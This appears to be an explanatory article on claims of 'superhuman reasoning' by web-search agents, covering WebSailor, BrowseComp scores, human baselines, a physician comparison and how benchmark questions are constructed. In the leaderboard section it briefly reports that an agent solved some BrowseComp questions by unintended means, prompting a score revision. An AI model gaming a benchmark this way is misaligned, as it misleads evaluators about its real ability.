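# Superhuman reasoning patterns in language-model agents: what the term means and how it is measured

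## Where the term comes from and what it claims

A "superhuman reasoning pattern" is a way of searching for or combining information that solves problems people rarely solve under stated conditions, and whose success does not come only from making more attempts. The term comes from artificial intelligence research on programs that answer hard questions by searching the web. Researchers have made related claims about mathematics, games and reading scientific literature.

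A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, takes in text and writes a continuation of it. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model selects an action, such as a web search, receives the result, and selects another action, until it produces an answer instead.

### One search, step by step

*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) reproduces a search of this kind in ten steps. The question comes from BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 web-search questions with short answers that are hard to find and easy to check. The task is to name the computer that a software developer bought with their father in the 1980s. The developer is described only through clues: they claimed to have built a solar-powered fridge, lived a rustic life in what they called "a hole in the map", remembered a developers' conference in Edinburgh, and enjoyed caving.

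The agent begins with a thought, a few sentences of written reasoning about what to do next. It then searches for several clues at once: developer, solar fridge, rustic lifestyle. The observation (the text the search tool returns) is no help. It includes a paper on a miniature solar refrigerator and a job advertisement. A second search, with more clues in each query, returns a list of conferences. The agent then reasons that "hole in the map" is odd enough to appear word for word in an interview, so it searches for the exact phrase. This third search finds a name in an article on a news site.

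Now that the agent has a candidate, it checks the remaining clues against him. A search for his name and the fridge finds articles about the fridge he designed, and an interview covers his conference memories. A search for his name and caving returns other people with similar names. The agent moves on, opens a post on the developer's own blog, and answers correctly, though none of the printed steps confirms the caving clue.

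Each search or page visit in this example is a tool call, one action sent to an outside tool. There are nine of them, six searches and three visits. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt: the thoughts, the tool calls and the results. Li and colleagues write it as

H = (τ₀, a₀, o₀, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τ_T, a_T, o_T),

where τ is a thought, a an action and o an observation. At every step the model produces its next thought and action from everything earlier in the record. (The name for this format is ReAct.)

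Counting tool calls is not straightforward. One search call can carry several queries, each of which returns ten results. A visit returns a summary of the page, which a second language model writes for whatever goal the agent stated.

### The argument of the WebSailor paper

Alibaba's Tongyi Lab released the WebSailor paper in July 2025. The paper argues that people have finite memory and fragile attention, and cannot follow many lines of search at once. It claims that commercial agents such as OpenAI's Deep Research have overcome these limits, and cites their BrowseComp scores as evidence.

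An ordinary multi-step question takes an agent one or two rounds of the loop, because each action is obvious from the last. BrowseComp questions have no such path. A naive search could need thousands of tool calls, and the results would overflow the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at one time. A successful agent has to compress the search into a few dozen steps. According to Li and colleagues, it can do so only by abandoning unpromising paths early and combining partial facts from different places. They call this process "strategic navigation and synthesis" and offer it as their example of superhuman reasoning patterns, but they don't define the term more strictly.

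The figure of thousands is an estimate that the paper doesn't derive. The opening step about human limits is also weaker than it first appears, at least for WebSailor. The agent works step by step, much as a person does, except that it can send several queries in one call. Its memory is also finite, and Li and colleagues trace many of its failures to attempts that ran past the context limit. If an agent like this outperforms people, it can't be only because it is free of limits on memory and parallel search.

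### Three levels of task

To identify which questions call for the pattern, the paper sorts them by how uncertain the answer is at the start and how hard that uncertainty is to reduce.

Level 1 questions have low uncertainty that is easy to resolve. For example, a model can answer "Who directed the film *Casablanca*?" from memory or with a single search.

Level 2 questions begin with more uncertainty, but the steps to resolve it are clear. For example, answering "In which city was the director of *Casablanca* born?" takes two look-ups in a fixed order. Questions that need a longer chain of look-ups take more work but don't require more ingenuity.

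Level 3 combines high uncertainty with no evident route to the answer. One of the paper's questions describes a Christian hymn by an unnamed writer who died around the middle of the fifth century. It asks for the name of a scientific chronology that reconstructs past environmental conditions and ends in the year of the writer's death. The answer is a tree-ring chronology for the years 300 to 450. Several writers and several chronologies might fit, and only the shared year connects the right pair.

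The levels are descriptions rather than measurements. In practice, Li and colleagues use the number of tool calls as a stand-in for difficulty, noting for instance that o3, an OpenAI model, needed up to 40 for some of their questions. *REDSearcher* (2026), a paper on another method of training search agents, later gave a more exact account. It represents each question as a graph, with people, films or places as the nodes and the stated relations as the links, and uses treewidth to measure how tangled the graph is. To define treewidth, the graph is covered with overlapping groups of nodes, arranged in a tree, so that every linked pair shares a group and the groups containing any given node are connected. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth, k, is the smallest width that any such arrangement can achieve. It roughly tracks how many unknowns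 a solver has to keep track of at once.

A chain of fathers and sons has k = 1, and the solver only ever needs the previous link. The authors' example for k = 2 asks in which 1990 gangster film the director cast his own daughter as the main character's daughter. Film, director and actress have to fit each other, so a wrong guess about one sends the solver back to the others. At k = 3, four unknowns each constrain all the rest. As a rough guide, the cost of reasoning grows as

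N · d^(k+1),

with N the number of steps and d the number of candidates at each. With five steps and ten candidates that comes to 500 for k = 1, 5,000 for k = 2 and 50,000 for k = 3. These are combinations to consider and not tool calls, but they show how a short question can plausibly produce a search space in the thousands.

Tangle alone doesn't make a question hard on the real web, because a single page may hold all the relevant facts. The gangster-film question is probably an example, since any decent article about the film would mention the casting. *REDSearcher* therefore adds a second quantity, the smallest number of separate documents that together contain the needed facts. Shortcuts are least likely to work when both numbers are high.

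Both schemes have the problem that a question's level depends partly on which model is answering it, since Level 1 includes whatever that model already knows. A question that was Level 3 for one model drops to Level 1 for a later model that was trained on the answer.

### How WebSailor learned, and how well it did

Li and colleagues wanted to produce the pattern in open models, which anyone can download. They generated Level 3 questions automatically by linking facts across web pages and then making the details vaguer. Stronger open models attempted these questions with search tools. The researchers kept only trajectories that ended in a correct answer, used more than five tool calls and stayed under 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They replaced the long-winded original thoughts with short justifications for each action, written by another model. That model had access to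 each action's result, so the thoughts in the training data are reasons supplied afterwards. The researchers then trained the agent to imitate a little over 2,000 of these examples.

Reinforcement learning followed. The agent attempts each question eight times and earns a reward for each attempt, nine tenths of it for a correct answer and one tenth for following the required format. Training then makes the steps of better-than-average attempts more likely and those of worse ones less likely. For an attempt with reward R, the signal is

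(R − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If all eight attempts at a question succeed, or all eight fail, the model has no difference to learn from. The researchers replace such questions in the batch with copies of questions that had mixed results. This made training two to three times faster than an earlier method that fetches new questions instead.

The largest version, WebSailor-72B, scored 12.0% on the English BrowseComp. The best earlier open agent in the comparison scored 3.8%, and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5%. WebSailor-72B came closer to Deep Research on a Chinese counterpart of the benchmark, scoring 30.1% against 42.9%.

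A separate table in the same paper gives scores for models that used browsing tools in the same loop but had none of this training. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open model, scored 9.5%, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 26.3%. The training therefore helped a mid-sized open model considerably, but at 12.0% it was still well behind the commercial models of its day. The paper nonetheless concludes that WebSailor's reasoning and tool use exceed human levels. Because the system fails about seven questions in eight, that claim needs a human score for comparison, and the paper doesn't give one.

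Comparing pass@1 with pass@3 is more informative about what the agent learned. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Reinforcement learning raised both figures on every benchmark, but it raised pass@1 by a much larger proportion. Suppose an agent solves a certain question one time in three, so its pass@1 is 33% and its pass@3 is about 70%. If training lifts its success rate to nine in ten, pass@1 nearly triples, while pass@3 rises only to 99.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the agent became more stable, and that one attempt now achieves close to what used to take several. This is a real improvement, but extra attempts by the old agent would have achieved a fair part of it, so it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning produced a new way of reasoning.

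### Three claims in one phrase

The term "superhuman reasoning patterns" combines three claims, and one can be true without the others. The first is that agents solve problems on which people mostly fail. The second is that they do this without brute force, that is, without trying very many options with little guidance about which to try next. The third, which is only implied, is that their method is different from anything people do.

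An agent that finds the fridge-builder's computer by running ten thousand queries and opening every page has used brute force to beat a person who gave up after an afternoon. Another agent could work exactly as a good reference librarian would, only faster and without getting tired. Its results may exceed any librarian's without brute force or a new method. An agent could also search in a way no person would think of and do badly.

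The paper's only direct evidence about people is a remark that manual evaluation confirmed human researchers could not solve its training questions within, for example, two hours. It doesn't report how many people tried or how many questions they attempted. A measured human score near zero would have made a striking comparison with o4-mini, which solved 47.3% of the same questions.

The case against brute force rests on the estimate that naive search is infeasible. If the estimate is right, it rules out exhaustive search, but not the many methods that fall between exhaustive search and good strategy. An agent can also finish in a few dozen steps because it guessed luckily or remembered the answer. MiroMind (2026), a company that develops research agents, described "brute-force trial-and-error" as endemic to existing agents when it announced its own. It said that checking each intermediate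 decision cut the average number of steps by about 82% on a hard subset of BrowseComp and raised accuracy by 26.4 points. These claims come from a press release for a product, so they deserve some skepticism. Still, if most of an agent's steps can be removed while its accuracy rises, those steps were probably not strategic.

The paper offers almost no evidence that agents search differently from people. It says that its training questions push a model towards reasoning that "may transcend established human patterns", but it never compares a person's search with an agent's. If anything, its worked example suggests the opposite, since any experienced searcher would also put an unusual phrase in quotation marks, get a name from it and then check the other clues.

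That gap matters less than it might seem. An agent that carried out a familiar method better than any person can would still achieve results that people can't, and its success would survive a fair comparison of effort, so it couldn't be explained by brute force.

### Where search agents stand in late 2026

Scores on BrowseComp have risen from about 50% to above 90% since Deep Research. OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol working alone and 92.2% for its "ultra" mode, which coordinates four agents in parallel by default. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Steel.dev, which compiles published scores and their test conditions, lists the open models Kimi K3 at 91.2% and AREX-2, a small model with 27 billion parameters, at 84.0%. It also lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 93.3% with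 several agents and 88.0% with one.

The developers themselves reported nearly all of these figures. OpenRouter, which sells access to many firms' models, ran its own test in August 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0% with a limit of 25 search turns.

| System | BrowseComp score | Conditions | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-72B (2025) | 12.0% | at most 30 tool calls | Li and colleagues |
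| Deep Research (2025) | 51.5% | commercial product | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | one agent | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | 92.2% | four agents in parallel | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | best result at any effort setting | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | maximum effort, older context compressed | Steel.dev |
| AREX-2 | 84.0% | up to 1,500 turns | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | one agent, up to 10 million tokens | Steel.dev |
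| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | at most 25 search turns | OpenRouter |

The ranking of the top scores means little. OpenRouter gives a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3% for its one figure, which includes most of the leading scores. Developers also revise their scores. Anthropic lowered the single-agent score of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more questions that the agent had solved by unintended means.

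The test conditions are better evidence about brute force than the scores are. The limit of 1,500 turns or 10 million tokens is far above "a few dozen steps", even if most attempts stop well before reaching it. But Claude Opus 5 lost less than two points when limited to 25 search turns, so at least one current model doesn't seem to need a huge search. This may be partly because it already knows some of the answers. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp without any tools.

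Newer models have displaced several of those in the table. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on a broad index of model ability and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The BrowseComp tables in OpenAI's July and September announcements compare models only with other models, not with people.

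## Which humans, which tasks and which kind of advantage

An agent that scores 90% on BrowseComp is superhuman only if people score less than that, and the human score depends on who takes the test and under what rules. So a claim that an agent is superhuman has no truth value until the person making it settles four things:

- the comparison group, which might be typical adults, trained annotators (people who write or answer questions for researchers), experts, the best person in the world or a team
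- the conditions, such as the time people get, their tools, their practice and their pay
- the range of tasks the claim covers
- the kind of advantage, since an agent can win by working faster, by running many copies of itself or by finding better lines of inquiry

Two people can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether an agent is superhuman if one compares it with a typical internet user and the other with a reference librarian.

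### WebSailor against people

Li and colleagues claim that WebSailor exceeds human levels, but they give no human score. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that paid annotators solved 30% of BrowseComp questions. The annotators could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. By this standard, WebSailor-72B is well below human level, with a score of 12.0%. Deep Research, which Li and colleagues also call superhuman, is above it, with 51.5%.

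The claim about WebSailor might still be true of other people, or under other conditions. Someone with ten minutes and no practice might well solve fewer than 12% of the questions. But Li and colleagues don't say which people they mean, and the only time limit they mention, two hours for their training questions, is close to the conditions under which the annotators did better than their agent.

The 30% is also the success rate of one person working alone. Suppose instead that a question counts as solved when any of three people solves it. If every person has a 30% chance on every question, the group fails only when all three fail, and its score is

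1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%.

Deep Research is now below human level, although nothing about the agent or the people has changed.

That calculation assumes all questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that 60% of people can solve each question in one half of the benchmark and nobody can solve the other half. One person still averages 30%, but the average chance that at least one of three people solves a question is only ½ × (1 − 0.4³) = 46.8%, so Deep Research scores higher again. In general, if p is the share of people who can solve a given question, the score for k people picked at random is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the questions. For three people, it lies between 30%, when everyone solves the same questions, and 65.7%, when all questions are equally hard. Nobody seems to have published the actual figure for BrowseComp.

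| How people get credit for a question | Human score | WebSailor-72B (12.0%) | Deep Research (51.5%) | Claude Opus 5 (90.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person solves it | 30% (measured) | below | above | above |
| Any of three, half the questions impossible | 46.8% (calculated) | below | above | above |
| Any of three, all questions equally hard | 65.7% (calculated) | below | below | above |
| Any of seven, all questions equally hard | 91.8% (calculated) | below | below | below |

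The right rule depends on the purpose. The single-person rate suits a decision about whether to hire a researcher or run an agent. To judge whether a problem is beyond people altogether, which is closer to what "superhuman" suggests, it is better to count whether at least one of several people solves it. The agent should then get several attempts too, so the fair comparison for any of three people is the agent's pass@3.

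LiveBrowseComp used an any-of-three rule to choose its questions. Three annotators tried each candidate question, and it was discarded if any of them solved it within 30 minutes, so the human score on the remaining 335 questions is zero under those conditions. A separate group, who spent at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 31%. An agent that scored 20% on these questions would be superhuman by the 30-minute standard but worse than an ordinary annotator by the two-hour standard.

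### How far above people

Beating the average annotator is also a fairly low bar. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale for comparing AI systems with people. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people can. An "emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. Only a system that outperforms every human is "superhuman".

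"Skilled adults" here means people who already have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in it. Morris and colleagues also rate narrow and general ability separately. The program Stockfish, for example, is superhuman at chess but has no general ability.

If annotators count as skilled searchers, an agent that beats their average is probably "competent", which is three levels below "superhuman". To place it any higher, researchers need scores for individual people, and these are often missing. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), for example, used ReliabilityBench, a set of questions that 189 residents of the United States and Britain, aged 19 to 78, had answered. The data contained nothing about the participants as individuals, so the researchers could calibrate how hard the questions were but couldn't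 compare a model with distinct groups of people. The 30% for BrowseComp has a similar limitation, because a single average doesn't show how well the best annotators did.

Establishing a high percentile also requires testing many people. If researchers test n people at random and none of them beats the agent, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3/n of the wider group would. Showing that an agent is in the top 1% therefore takes around 300 people, and no sample can show that it beats everyone. Chess avoids this problem because ratings identify the strongest players and a program can play against them. Web search has no such ranking, so it is practically impossible to show by measurement that a search agent is "superhuman" in Morris and colleagues' sense, however capable it is.

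### Which tasks

*LiveBrowseComp* tested 11 agents on BrowseComp and on new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. People found the two sets about equally hard, scoring 30% on BrowseComp and 31% on the new questions. The agents scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp, but between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions. GLM 5.0, for example, scored 59.0% on BrowseComp, almost twice the human score, and 28.5% on the new questions, about level with people. The paper attributes the higher BrowseComp scores to facts the models already knew. Whatever the reason, a claim that GLM 5.0 is superhuman at web search would need to specify the type of question.

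Results on much easier tasks are a further reason not to generalise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer without expertise. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants, so the researchers could measure whether a model that answers one correctly also answers the other three correctly.

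The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and succeeded at least once in every family of four related prompts. But they got all four prompts right in an average of only 85.8% of families, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. A developer could cite the single-attempt figure to claim that the models had mastered these tasks, but a user who needs the right answer every time would find a failure in about one family in seven.

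Most of that drop would be expected even if errors were independent. A model with an independent 97% chance on each prompt gets all four right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time, and so would a person with the same error rate. The 85.8% therefore makes these models worse than people only if people do better under the same all-four rule. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the scores probably understate how well models do on easy questions in general.

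Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text and symbols. A model that can find an obscure document may still be unable to count mugs. A claim of superhuman reasoning should therefore cover only the kinds of tasks tested, and it should specify whether the model succeeds once, usually or every time.

### Speed, copies and quality

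In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom was describing systems that far surpass humans in nearly everything, which a search agent does not, but his division is still useful for describing smaller advantages.

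An agent has a speed advantage if it reads fifty pages while a person reads one, and a collective advantage if it runs as several copies that each follow their own lead. It would have a quality advantage if it were better at choosing what to look for, for example by noticing which of six vague clues is likely to lead to a name. In published BrowseComp results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.8 points higher when it coordinated four agents than when it worked alone, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 5.3 points higher with several. Both scored at least 88% with one agent, so copies explain only a small part of their lead over people, although a single agent can also send several queries at once.

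One way to distinguish speed, collective and quality advantages is to ask what people would need to catch up with the agent. The advantage is speed if more time would close the gap, and collective if more people would. Any gap that remains after a generous allowance of both is the best candidate for a quality advantage.

By this test, it is still unclear whether agents have an advantage of quality. The annotators had at least two hours per question and failed on 70% of them, so an agent that answers in minutes does more than save them time. But they might have solved many more with a week. As the last row of the table above shows, seven people could, in the most favourable case, match Claude Opus 5 even if none of them searched better than the average annotator. Unlike a superhuman score, a superhuman reasoning pattern has to involve some advantage of quality, because speed and copies only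 provide more attempts.

### Leaderboards and their human rows

Similar problems came up before search agents existed. Around 2020, language models began to overtake the human scores on public leaderboards for reading and reasoning tests such as SQuAD and SuperGLUE. Simone Tedeschi and colleagues examined these results in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023; NLU is natural language understanding). They found that people and models had often answered different sets of questions, with the human score based on a small sample, and that some of the official answers were wrong. The benchmark papers also gave incomplete information about who the people were, how they had trained and how much they were paid.

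Errors in a test's official answers can put people at a disadvantage to models. A model trained on thousands of examples from the same source can learn to reproduce its mistakes, while a careful person will give the right answer and lose the point. A model's small lead over people on such a test may come entirely from questions that the people answered correctly.

Practice has improved since, but unevenly. For LiveBrowseComp, the same group of people attempted questions from both benchmarks. The published details include the annotators' pay, about $9.60 an hour, but not how many people took part. Models may also have seen the questions before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) flagged 13.8% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, as contaminated, meaning they had probably leaked into training data. The paper concludes that current benchmarks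 can't settle whether models are truly smarter than humans.

### A model against physicians

Medicine has one of the better-documented comparisons with a named group of experts. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments and claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". *Science* published the final version in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, with "superhuman" removed from the title and abstract.

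The model's most convincing win was on five written cases about managing a patient. Its median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians who could use ordinary resources such as internet search. Physicians who could also consult GPT-4, an older model, scored 41%, so access to GPT-4 closed only a small part of the gap. The human scores came from an earlier trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, which randomly assigned 92 practising physicians to work with or without GPT-4.

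Other results don't support the word "superhuman". On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, the model scored 97% and physicians with ordinary resources scored 74%. After adjusting for differences between cases and between people, Brodeur and colleagues estimated the model's lead at 20.2 points, with a 95% range from −0.4 to 40.9, which includes zero. This result is too weak to support the claim in the *Science* abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments.

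The sixth experiment got most of the attention because it used the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The o1 model and two attending (fully qualified) physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the notes available at each of three stages. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from the model. The figures below are the share of cases in which a list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

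| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in the emergency room (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages. The preprint had 79 cases and figures within about three points of these, so the data had hardly changed when the claim of superhuman performance was removed.

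The study describes its human baseline as "hundreds of physicians". One experiment used data from 553 practitioners, but the emergency comparison used two physicians. In You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, the emergency physician Kristen Panthagani points out that both were specialists in internal medicine. The comparison included no emergency doctors, who have far more practice at diagnosing from very little information. She also notes that the model's advantage disappeared at admission, the stage that internal medicine doctors normally handle.

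That last observation fits her explanation but doesn't establish it. By the time of admission, the notes contain much of other doctors' reasoning, which would narrow the gap for anyone, and the second physician was still 12 points behind the model. Her point about the group still holds. The experiment supports a claim about two internists reading notes, and extending that claim to emergency doctors would require another experiment.

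Critics also questioned the task. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model had offered second opinions from text and hadn't made decisions in real time or managed patients. Panthagani adds that an emergency doctor first seeing a patient mainly aims to find out whether something could kill them. A list of five diagnoses for chest pain should include a heart attack even when heartburn is more likely, so a good emergency doctor may score worse on overall accuracy. She would rather know how often the model misses a deadly condition. Brodeur and colleagues measured something close to this in another experiment on 18 teaching cases with diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The model's lists included a median of 92% of those diagnoses, which was not significantly better than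 attending physicians or doctors still in training.

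## Building tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check

To show that an agent can answer questions that people can't, evaluators have to mark its answers without first solving the questions themselves. They therefore need questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. Trying every combination on a lock, for example, takes hours, but testing a given one takes seconds.

Question writers make tasks hard to solve and easy to check by working backwards. They start from a fact they already know and describe it so indirectly that a reader will struggle to identify it. Because they don't have to solve the questions themselves, they can quickly write ones they couldn't have solved. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside contributors earned 60 to 70 dollars for every 10 to 15 questions about Korea, which took roughly four hours, or 16 to 24 minutes a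 question. Native Korean speakers who later had 30 minutes for each of 30 such questions solved one.

### How people wrote BrowseComp

Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, describe how BrowseComp questions were written. The writer chose a person, place or thing, then selected a combination of its properties that fitted nothing else. The question lists these properties, and the solver has to identify what they describe. In one example, the answer is a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement.

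Each question then had to pass two difficulty checks. First, another person had to fail to answer it within ten minutes, which also lowers human scores on the remaining questions. Second, the AI systems of the time had to fail, including ChatGPT with and without browsing and an early version of Deep Research. This selection partly explains those systems' low scores at launch.

Because the answers are short, marking is nearly mechanical. A language model compares the agent's answer with the reference answer the writer supplied. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 200 automatic marks of this kind by hand and disagreed with one.

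*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese counterpart of the benchmark, follows the same plan but adds a test against ordinary search engines. Writers tried three sets of keywords on each of Baidu, Bing and Google, and revised the question if the answer appeared on any first page of results. Other annotators still removed 76 of the 480 resulting questions after a ten-minute check.

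### Why vague clues work

An example with invented numbers shows why finding an answer can be harder than checking it. Suppose a question asks for a botanist who was born in the 1870s, came from a port city, taught in a school before taking up botany and once lost a manuscript in a fire. Suppose also that 20,000 botanists appear somewhere online and that the four clues are independent.

| Clue | Share who fit | Number who fit this clue | Number who fit this clue and all those above |
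|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the 1870s | 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Came from a port city | 1 in 5 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Taught in a school first | 1 in 20 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Lost a manuscript in a fire | 1 in 100 | 200 | 0.2 |

No single clue gets a solver far, but together they leave almost nobody. The final 0.2 is the average number of botanists who would fit all four by chance, in addition to the one the writer had in mind. In general, with N candidates and clues that fit shares p₁, p₂, …, p_m of them, the number of chance matches is

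λ = N · p₁ · p₂ · … · p_m.

Suppose each look-up takes three minutes. Confirming a proposed botanist takes four look-ups, or 12 minutes. The fire is the rarest clue, but nobody keeps a list of botanists who lost manuscripts. A solver could instead use the birth dates in a biographical dictionary to narrow the search to 2,000 people, then look up each one for a fire. About 20 of them would need another look-up or two, so working through the whole list would take around 101 hours. A solver who stopped at the first match would take half that on average, which is still about 250 times as long as confirming a proposed answer. A strategic searcher would avoid the list, perhaps by guessing how a biographer would describe the fire and searching for those words.

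The checker has to test every clue, since 20 botanists fit the first three by chance. Models' wrong answers also often fit many of the clues but not all. Zhao and colleagues had two models split BrowseComp questions into separate requirements and look for evidence on each. They then examined five wrong answers per model, a very small sample. GPT-5-mini marked 43% of the requirements as met by its own wrong answers, and Gemini 3 Flash marked 81% as met by its own.

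### How large the gap is in practice

The best evidence on how much work checking takes comes from *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to pair each BrowseComp question with the web pages that support its answer. The original dataset contains no sources, so the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the questions and answers and asked it to find a page for each clue. Fourteen students then confirmed the evidence for each clue in 1,005 questions and marked the passages that supported it.

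This took over 400 hours, or about 24 minutes a question. The annotators who solved 30% of BrowseComp had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. If they gave up on every question they didn't solve, they spent more than four and a half hours on failed attempts for each answer they found. Checking therefore took roughly a tenth as long as solving, though it was still much slower than "easy" suggests.

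Only 830 of the 1,005 questions passed. The others failed most often because o3's evidence was incomplete and the student couldn't complete it after searching for at least another 20 minutes. For those questions, even a person who knows the answer may be unable to confirm it with reasonable effort.

Models also check better than they solve, though the gap is smaller than the published figures make it look. GPT-5-mini answered 49.5% of a sample of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly in one attempt. When Zhao and colleagues let it make four attempts and check each answer clue by clue, it selected a correct answer for 99.2% of the questions that it had answered correctly at least once. But the published percentages imply that about 81% of the attempts on those questions were correct, so picking an answer at random would have succeeded about 81% of the time. Checking raised that rate to 99%,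 and on another benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, it raised the rate from about 68% to 80%.

### Parallel clues and chains

The botanist question is what Lee and colleagues call a parallel question, in which several independent clues have to fit the same answer. K-BrowseComp has 140 parallel questions and 160 chained questions, in which each result is needed for the next step. Contributors had to include at least four clues or four steps in each question.

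One of the parallel questions asks for a song that is the fourth track on a 2025 album, has a five-character Korean title, and contains the word for "it's okay" seven times in its lyrics. A chained question starts from item 29 of the Korean-language paper in a June 2018 mock university entrance exam. The solver has to identify the poem in that item, then the poet, then the poet's tenth published collection, and finally the thirteenth poem in that collection.

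The chain gives the solver an obvious place to start and a definite result at each step, so the total work is roughly the sum of the work for each link. However, an early mistake makes everything after it wrong. The song question has no obvious starting point, and a solver who takes the clues one at a time has to remember which candidates are still possible. Lee and colleagues describe a model that looked up the clues to a K-pop group separately, never combined them, and returned a group that did not meet one of the conditions.

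Chains are also much easier to check for a second answer. A book has only one thirteenth poem, and if every link has a single value, so does the whole question. For the song question, however, a checker would have to go through every album released in 2025 to be sure that only one song fits. But plain chains belong to WebSailor's Level 2, where the route is clear from the start, so a writer who wants to test strategic search has to use the kind of question that is hardest to check for a second answer.

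### How WebSailor generates questions

Handwritten questions are too few for training, so Li and colleagues automated the method of working backwards. Their program builds a small map of related facts, takes a piece of it and writes a question about that piece:

1. It queries Wikidata, a public database of facts, for a rare entity, such as a little-known person or place.
2. It searches the web for this entity and extracts its features.
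3. It finds related entities, collects their features too, and links them to the first one in a graph.
4. It moves at random, either to one of the new entities or back to an earlier one, and expands the graph from there.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the graph has a set number of links.
6. It samples a connected part of the graph and writes a question and answer from the facts in it.
7. It makes the clues vague. An exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", a founder's name shrinks to an initial, and a market share becomes "less than 1%".

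The method scales easily because one graph contains a huge number of smaller ones. It is less clear whether it produces tangled questions. Li and colleagues say that going back to earlier nodes gives a densely connected graph, but if each new entity is linked only to the one that led to it, the result is a tree, which branches but has no loops. Every tree has a width of 1 by the treewidth measure in *REDSearcher*, the same as a simple chain.

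The successor paper, *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), seems to recognise the problem. It observes that growing a graph outwards from a seed tends to produce tree-like structures, so the researchers add links that close loops. The denser graphs contain too many parts to enumerate, so the new program samples parts by random walk and checks that they differ in shape. The researchers also introduce kinds of uncertainty other than vague clues, which they say exercise only some of the skills a "super-human" agent needs.

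### More than one right answer

Vague clues make a question harder, but they also make it more likely that more than one answer fits. In the botanist example, the expected number of chance matches, λ, was 0.2. If such matches occur independently, the chance that there are none is about e^(−λ), or 82%. If the clue "born in the second half of the nineteenth century" replaces "born in the 1870s", and half of all botanists fit it, λ rises to 1 and the probability that the answer is unique falls to 37%.

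After inspecting some of WebSailor's questions, Li and colleagues concluded that models scored low partly because some questions lack a unique answer. They maintain that the reference answer always satisfies the clues, but an agent that finds a different answer satisfying the same clues is still marked wrong, so some of the questions' apparent difficulty comes from the marking.

People who write questions by hand also produce some with more than one correct answer. Of the 404 BrowseComp-ZH questions that had passed the difficulty check, Zhou and colleagues rejected 115 (28%) because another answer also fitted. A question in BrowseComp-Plus asked which team an esports player had previously played for. The reference answer was Jin Air Green Wings, but Zhao and colleagues found that he had also played for two other teams.

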